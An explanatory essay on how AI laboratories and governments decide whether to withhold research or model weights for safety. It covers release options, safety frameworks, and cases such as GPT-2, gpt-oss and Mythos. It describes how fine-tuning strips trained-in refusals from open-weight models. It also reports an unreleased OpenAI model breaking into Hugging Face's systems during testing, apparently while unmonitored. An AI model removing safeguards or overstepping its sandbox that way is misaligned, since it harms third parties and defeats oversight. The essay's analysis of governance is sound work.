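# Who decides when safety justifies withholding AI research, and by what standard

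## What is withheld, and what a rule for withholding must settle

Artificial intelligence researchers publish most of their work where anyone can read it, and many leading conferences also ask for the code and data. Laboratories have always kept some work back, mostly for practical and commercial reasons. Since about 2019, they have more often justified withholding work by saying it would help somebody do serious harm. A safety exception is a rule or promise to share research unless sharing it would be too dangerous. Such an exception is easy to agree to in general but hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as too dangerous, and whoever decides often has something to gain from the answer.

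Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, gave an early statement of the problem. They found both sides of it in the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of principles from 2018. Under one principle, it is prudent to restrict access when misuse of an AI system would endanger public health or safety and is highly likely. Under another, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all." They wrote after OpenAI had divided the field by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model. They asked what the disagreement was about and what a procedure for settling it would have to contain, without trying to say who was right.

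### What a laboratory can hold back

A laboratory can release some products of a research project and withhold others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts these products into the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help outsiders rebuild it. A safety exception should depend on how close each one brings its recipient to having a working system.

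| Material | What the recipient gains | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | The idea, and the knowledge that it works | Skill, data, computing power and the details the paper leaves out |
| A training method | A recipe for a similar model | Data, computing power and working code |
| Code | A recipe that runs | Data and computing power |
| Evaluation results | Evidence of what the model can do and where it fails | The model |
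| Access to a hosted model | Use of the model on its owner's terms | Permission, which the owner can withdraw |
| Weights | The finished model, to run, alter and pass on | Hardware to run it |

The boundaries are rough. The Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder body that has drafted publication guidance for the field, points out that announcing a new capability could sometimes be dangerous even before anyone shares a method. It also distinguishes between kinds of code, because a script that trains a model on a single chip is much less useful to a malicious user than one that trains it across hundreds.

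Evaluation results differ from the other items in the table because they help a would-be attacker relatively little and let everyone else judge whether the laboratory was right to withhold the rest. A detailed account of what a model does well could still give an attacker ideas. If a laboratory withholds both the model and its test results, outsiders have to trust it on both.

Full openness was never the norm in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers always publish systems that others can run, and many leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication. Because researchers already withhold a good deal for other reasons, outsiders will struggle to tell when something is being withheld for safety.

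### Why weights are the hard case

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, but someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is called open-weight release. People often call this "open source", but the term is imprecise because the developer usually doesn't release the training code and data.

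A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and it restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and cannot recall. The paper puts that model's downloads at over three million a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete the file, which would deter many casual users, but anyone who had kept a copy could post it elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

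A developer can release a closed model later, but it can never close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the company could still release the model later. Withholding a model by mistake does real harm, but the developer can reverse that decision.

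Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, sit outside the model, and a person running the weights at home can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, can undo these cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes erodes the refusals by accident. Licence terms do not make up for the lost safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

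Developers have one better defence: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what a user might later want to extract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as ten times as effective as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Filtering has markedly reduced what some models know about biological weapons risks, but one attempt on gpt-oss did little. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, and that a realistic aim is to make this burdensome.

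Hardware also limits who can use published AI components. *Beyond Release*, a 2025 paper on access to AI systems, separates what is available from what people can use, and treats a published component as useless to anyone without the means to run it. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That is a fair point about the day of release, but it is less reassuring over the long term, because users can rent computing power, hardware gets cheaper, and the published weights remain available.

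Sharing weights with only a select group is an unreliable compromise. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after twelve days, according to Solaiman.

### The model its owner can switch off

A hosted model stays on the owner's machines. Users send it requests and get answers back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls the controlled version of this structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. Users can still get round the safeguards with tricks known as jailbreaks, but the owner may notice and can patch the model for everyone at once.

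An owner that keeps a model's weights private can cut off access quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was working to restore them. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could not have shut the models down or restored them.

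Governments disagree on whether using a hosted model is the same as receiving it. The June directive treated foreign access as an export. China's draft controls of October 2026 cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### The case for openness and the case for exceptions

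Openness lets other researchers repeat an experiment and catch its errors. It also lets outsiders check what a developer says about its own product, and some of that work, including research into a model's internal workings, requires more than API access. Competitors can build on a published model without paying to train their own. Defenders such as hospitals and banks can study attacks using a model they run on their own premises. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, emphasizes the last two benefits most. Open models help many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, so the letter is best read as advocacy by interested parties. It does acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control."

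People who accept all of this can still disagree about exceptions, and Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the disagreement to three kinds of belief. One concerns the risks on each side, since misuse can do great harm and secrecy can concentrate power in a few rich companies and countries. Another concerns whether withholding works. A rival may soon release the same thing, and then the delay does little good unless somebody uses it to build defences. Software companies use such delays to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. The Partnership on AI notes that AI often has no equivalent, because a danger such as convincing fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, and there is no vendor to notify.

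The remaining beliefs are about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to justify building procedures now. That question is largely settled, since several leading developers had reported by 2025 that their models were approaching the danger thresholds in their own policies. It has become harder to tell whether withholding works, because the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year at the start of 2026. Much now depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means.

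### Six questions for any system

In 2019 Whittlestone and Ovadya asked what forms a release can take, when each is appropriate, how people should choose, who should take part, and who should run and pay for the process. Those questions suit a research community setting its own norms. The designers of a system with real power to withhold research, especially one the state enforces, have to answer harder questions.

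1. What triggers review? Google's 2019 policy was to review research for potential abuse before making it available. A system could instead look only at models above some level of capability, or wait for a complaint. For weights, a trigger that comes after publication is useless.

2. Who decides? Developers usually understand the system best, but they rarely employ people who understand all its effects on the world, and they have money at stake. Officials have other interests and may know less about the model.

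3. By what test? Google listed factors, among them the scale of benefit against harm, the uniqueness of the work and the options for mitigation. A list of factors tells a reviewer what to think about. It does not say how much danger is too much.

4. Who bears the burden of proof? Özcan and colleagues would open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, so a developer who cannot show this keeps the weights. The Microsoft letter wants protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms," which puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict. Evidence about a new model is usually thin, and when it is thin this choice decides the case.

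5. What appeal is there? A developer may want to contest an order to withhold, and outside researchers may want to contest a developer's own refusal. In the United States the constitutional position is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should carry free-speech protections regardless. Nobody can usefully appeal against a release of weights once it has happened.

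6. When does secrecy end? The Partnership on AI suggests several devices: a release date announced in advance, an event that triggers release (such as a rival nearing the same result), or a fixed date for looking at the decision again. Without something of the sort, work can stay secret through inertia long after the reason has gone.

### Three ways a system can fail

A standard is vague to the extent that two competent people could apply it to the same facts and reach different decisions. In June 2026, by Anthropic's account, the government treated a demonstrated jailbreak of Fable 5 as grounds for suspending access. The company examined what it believed was the same report and saw minor flaws that other public models could find just as well.

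Capture occurs when whoever decides whether to withhold or release research uses that power for their own commercial or political ends. The Partnership on AI imagines a company whose restrictive release policy protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility." Capture can also lead to release, as when a company gives away a tool early so that everyone comes to depend on it.

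A rule for withholding is verifiable if someone other than the decider can check that the stated danger is real and that the decider followed the rule. The June directive did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern behind it, so there was little for anyone to check. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released a series of advanced open models in 2025 with no public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Meta had followed its rules.

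### Three systems

Under self-governance, each laboratory decides for itself what to withhold, often using a safety framework. This is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. US export law lets the government require a licence before a controlled item goes to a foreign country or person, but it exempts most information already public and the results of research intended for open publication. The nearest American precedent for a secrecy law covering AI is the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes a class of nuclear information "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it.

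## How an AI laboratory decides whether to release

When a laboratory decides for itself whether to release, its safety framework is the closest thing it has to a rulebook. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both set out the steps from a model's first tests to final sign-off. The companies wrote them for models, so they offer little guidance to a researcher deciding whether to publish a paper or a training method. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in August 2026, when it announced that it was rewriting the document.

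### From the first test to the signature

OpenAI's safety framework covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally and some systems that only its own staff use. Staff start with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a danger threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, since an attacker would try to do the same. The biology tests cover the stages of developing a weapon, from idea to release, with questions such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

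The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, perhaps by outside testers. It does not have to follow the scores, and its finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence."

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the company must then have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then also be in place during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

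If the model is rated High, staff write a second report listing the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards performed in tests, and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation.

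For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results in each area and its reasons, with redactions to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a recent example, includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

Anthropic relies on a periodic Risk Report. Its experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's responsible scaling policy, then "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Besides helping to make this decision, the officer makes the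 judgment calls on what the policy means.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, it analyses that model separately. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic must give the full text to at least 200 employees, and since July it has had to disclose where it redacted the public version.

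Employees of both companies can report suspected breaches, but an outsider who disagrees with a decision cannot appeal it under either framework. The frameworks restrict when a company can release a model, but they set no test for withholding one. A company can therefore withhold a model for commercial reasons without finding that it is dangerous.

### What the thresholds ask

The two companies divide up the dangers differently, and much depends on adjectives.

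| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole engineering cycle unaided | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds such work back |
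| Cyberattacks | High: removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | High: as good as a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Can replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |
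| Sabotage by the AI itself | Related abilities are under study, with no threshold | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |

Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of controls to each level of capability. It found these lists too rigid and now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It concedes that under this approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's."

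Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If so, Meta committed to stop developing the model unless it could reduce the risk. It also committed not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out such a scenario, even if the model would not uniquely enable it.

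The word "uniquely" builds marginal risk into the threshold, so the more dangerous the models already in circulation, the harder it is for a new one to count as dangerous. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework, tracks only "net new" harms, but it measures them against the tools available in a fixed year so that the threshold doesn't rise each time another developer publishes a model.

### One result under two frameworks

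In early August 2026, Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, did well enough on preliminary tests of hacking ability that the company could not "rule out Critical capability level at this time." OpenAI tightened security and continued testing. It concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first it had classified at that level.

Careful people could have disagreed about whether the early result met the threshold, which depends on how many systems count as "many" and whether a test environment is "hardened" in the way a bank or a power grid is. They could also have disagreed about what should follow. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the April 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, which could be read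 as either a halt or a slowdown. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it paused about two weeks of one kind of training and put its largest training run on hold.

The same result crosses no named threshold in Anthropic's policy, because none of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The result might count as evidence about sabotage if the company relied heavily on the system and gave it access to sensitive assets. Anthropic could also add cyberattacks to the threats its Risk Report covers, and it keeps the right to pause whenever it chooses. So it might well have acted much as OpenAI did, but its policy would not have required it to.

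Numerical thresholds give limited help, because laboratories set them at different levels and they can be hard to apply. Suppose AI progress ran at three times its earlier pace and automation was the likely cause. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, but fall short of OpenAI's speed test for Critical, which is a fivefold gain over 2024 sustained for several months. Anthropic revised the wording of its test in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." In February, under an earlier version, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out a crossing took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

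An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the level of assurance OpenAI promises and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." It also points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. That seems the more serious complaint, because the choice of test largely determines whether a model reaches a threshold.

### Where weights get different treatment

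OpenAI treats publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change in deployment, which can trigger a reassessment. Testers must also account for what recipients will be able to do with the model. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should fine-tune the model themselves, because others will do so after the release.

The larger difference is in the safeguards. OpenAI describes three ways to argue that the risk from malicious users is under control: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trusted people have access. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can no longer monitor use or restrict access, and users can cheaply fine-tune the model to stop refusing. An open-weight model therefore has to be safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not state this as a rule, but it is hard to see how a model rated High in capability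 could pass the safeguards review if its weights were public.

Anthropic's policy treats model weights as something to protect from theft and has no procedure for publishing them. In Anthropic's view, a developer whose model could help people with basic training build known weapons should show that theft of the weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to hold off well-resourced attackers, and publishing the weights would defeat its purpose.

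### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had to apply its framework to weights in 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the tests. People could remove the model's refusals once they had its weights, so testing it unmodified would have shown little. The researchers instead acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and OpenAI's training tools, and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

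They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them, with access to a web browser, by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

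OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with two kinds of model. The first was its own closed model, o3, which it had already judged to be below High in both areas. If the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. The second was open-weight models that anybody could already download, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This second comparison showed what the release would add.

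The altered model did worse than o3 in both areas. Compared with the open models, it had at most a slight lead in biology, and at least one of them came close to it on most of the biology tests without special training. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High. The researchers say their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than running a model with its refusals intact, and other developers could copy it. But the argument depends on OpenAI's own judgment that o3 was below High. The study covered only two areas, and it used questions and computer exercises as substitutes for real attacks. Nobody tried to follow the model's advice in a laboratory. Fine-tuning methods and tools also improve, which is why OpenAI's framework treats any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound,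 rather than a ceiling." OpenAI could not recall the gpt-oss weights if later methods drew out more dangerous abilities.

Comparing a new model only with other open models has a further problem. Each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the danger can grow a lot over a series of releases without any developer taking a large step. Comparing the model with o3 as well guards against this, because it ties the decision to a fixed level of danger.

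Because outsiders have the weights, they can at least look for a worse result than OpenAI found, but they could only start once the release was irreversible.

### Removing the dangerous material first

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. Suppose a laboratory removes whatever it can find on cyberattacks before training a model whose weights it plans to publish. The model scores 80% on a hacking test. It would have scored 90% without the filtering, and the laboratory's previous model scored 35%.

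Filtering has doubled the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%, but the model still scores more than twice as high as the one before it. Both comparisons are correct, and a company that wants to release the model will prefer the first.

Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology, because hacking draws on ordinary programming, which no laboratory wants to remove. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is easier to separate from what most customers need.

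The developer also cannot tell from the test score alone whether the model is safe enough to publish. The developer needs a threshold to compare the score with, and a score of 80% on a hacking test does not show whether a model can break into well-defended systems by itself.

### When a rival releases first

Both companies allow for the possibility that a less careful competitor will develop a dangerous ability first. This is reasonable, since withholding an ability from one more product may protect nobody if it is already freely available, and a cautious laboratory that stops alone leaves development to the others. But the same reasoning also offers a very convenient justification to a company that wants to release a product.

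OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. The requirement to be more protective is weak when the rival has published its model's weights, because anyone can remove the model's refusals and almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective than that.

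A rival's release could also influence OpenAI's decision without OpenAI invoking the clause written for that purpose. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not extend the clause's duty of public acknowledgement to this step.

Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments depend on competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original 2023 policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version replaced that promise with plans the company expects to carry out on its own and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

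Anthropic retains a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their protections. Neither duty applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a commercial laboratory will feel most pressure to release. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

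Competition makes one procedural check stricter. If the argument for going ahead depends largely on risks that other developers' systems already make unavoidable, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish how it compared itself with competitors and acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own share of that risk is small.

### Who can change the text

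At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes added checks, such as letting the Trust request outside review, and others revised thresholds.

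An earlier revision of the policy shows how a company can end up judging its own compliance. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Although this explanation is plausible and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the lapses, the company was extending a deadline it had itself missed.

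OpenAI announced its current rewrite under more pressure. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the announcement both to Astra and to another unreleased model, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the second model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs, so a company also saves a good deal of money if it decides that a model falls below the threshold for monitoring.

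Legal duties can limit a laboratory's freedom to amend its framework. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation, but the new one includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

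## What laboratories have withheld, and for what reasons

OpenAI promised to share its work years before any AI laboratory had a safety framework. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, committed the new nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." The certificate did not define "applicable", which could mean "when this would be safe" or just "when we think it makes sense". The second reading leaves a company far more room to withhold research once it has something valuable to sell.

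### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI made a firmer promise in its 2016 application to the US tax authority for charitable status. According to the journalist Thalia Beaty (2024), the company said it would regularly publish its results and share its software under open-source licences, although it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property.

The founders had already discussed sharing less. On January 2, 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too fast for anyone to react. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share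 the science." Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI later published the exchange to show that Musk had known it planned to become less open. Sutskever added in the same sentence that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes." Openness helped the new laboratory hire people away from Google.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future." The Charter mentions no commercial reason for publishing less. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* offers two possible explanations for why OpenAI later stopped openly releasing its largest models. OpenAI may have believed it was close to building the AI that Sutskever had described, or it may have used that belief as an excuse to keep its research proprietary.

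### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded a competitor, xAI, and sued in February 2024. *Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2024) alleges that he had a "Founding Agreement" with Altman and Brockman under which OpenAI would share what it built, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations," and would not withhold anything for commercial advantage.

Musk's main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without describing its design. He alleged "on information and belief", the lawyers' phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove, that this secrecy was "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety." OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had attributed the missing details to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did not say what it would have published without competitors, so a reader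 cannot tell how much the safety reason mattered.

Musk cited the certificate as a record of the alleged agreement, but the certificate commits OpenAI only to "seek" to open technology "when applicable", and it does not make safety the sole exception. He dropped the first suit and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. The judge dismissed his claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, as his lawyers acknowledge in *Second Amended Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2025). They kept the allegation that OpenAI's leaders had started withholding the nonprofit's research to profit from it.

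The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their finding was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder (2026) reported.

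The trial therefore settled only a question about dates, leaving open whether OpenAI had made a binding promise of openness, whether it had broken that promise, and whether only danger could have excused breaking it. If the appeal fails, no court will have ruled on what "when applicable" means.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a version less than a tenth the size of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and key parts of the data because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. Its evidence was largely the model's own output, including a coherent nine-paragraph news article about unicorns generated from a two-sentence prompt.

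Some researchers approved of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recounts that others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". OpenAI released a larger version in May, shared the largest versions with partners working on countermeasures, and published the full model in November.

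By then, the programmer Connor Leahy had reproduced the full GPT-2 model by himself. He planned to publish it but decided not to, because he wanted to support the habit of releasing such models carefully. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the largest version of a similar model, partly because OpenAI's reasoning had persuaded them. OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 out of circulation alone, and the delay lasted as long as it did partly because others chose to cooperate.

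The feared harms had not appeared by November, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, probably in part because similar models were already available. OpenAI's prediction was poor, but that does not prove the critics' common claim that its warning about GPT-2 was hype. A wrong prediction can be sincere, and OpenAI released the model once the evidence went against its prediction.

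OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, so it gained mostly publicity from withholding the model. It had incorporated its profit-making arm in September 2018, before anybody outside the company had heard of GPT-2, so the arm's launch in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, is weak evidence of a commercial motive. The commercial benefit of withholding is much clearer with GPT-3. In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on that model, kept the weights, and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to it.

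### Google DeepMind's papers and Meta's weights

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has withheld papers for commercial reasons that had little to do with danger, if its staff described them accurately. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now made researchers persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Those researchers understood that the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting. Rivals had already built their businesses on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google published in 2017.

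Ordinary commercial caution explains an embargo of that kind, without any appeal to safety. More troublingly, one person alleged in the same report that DeepMind had declined to publish research that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. If that is true, the company suppressed evidence about risk. The account rests on anonymous sources, and DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its researchers' ability to publish.

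Meta went from advocating open weights to keeping its newest models closed. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because selling access to models was not its business. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta released its Muse Spark models in 2026 without their weights and says it plans to open a later version.

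In 2025 Zuckerberg expressed a general worry about future systems but didn't tie it to any test result. Meta had also spent heavily to catch up with its rivals, and keeping the model closed stops them from building on its work. Meta plans to open a later version, which makes danger a less convincing explanation for closing this one, unless the open model turns out to be weaker or Meta first removes some of its abilities. A company waiting until it had less to lose commercially would also close this model and open a later one.

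### Mythos and the return of "too dangerous"

Anthropic made the best-documented safety claim in this history on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and refused to release it to the public, saying the model was too good at breaking into software. It let partners use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic supported the claim with specific findings. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting it. On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two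 in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic chose the examples and ran the tests, but other people can examine a flaw in public software once someone identifies it, so this evidence is much better than OpenAI's unicorn story. Outsiders also reported the same general trend. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-written security reports went from obvious rubbish to worth reading within about a month, though he was not describing Mythos in particular.

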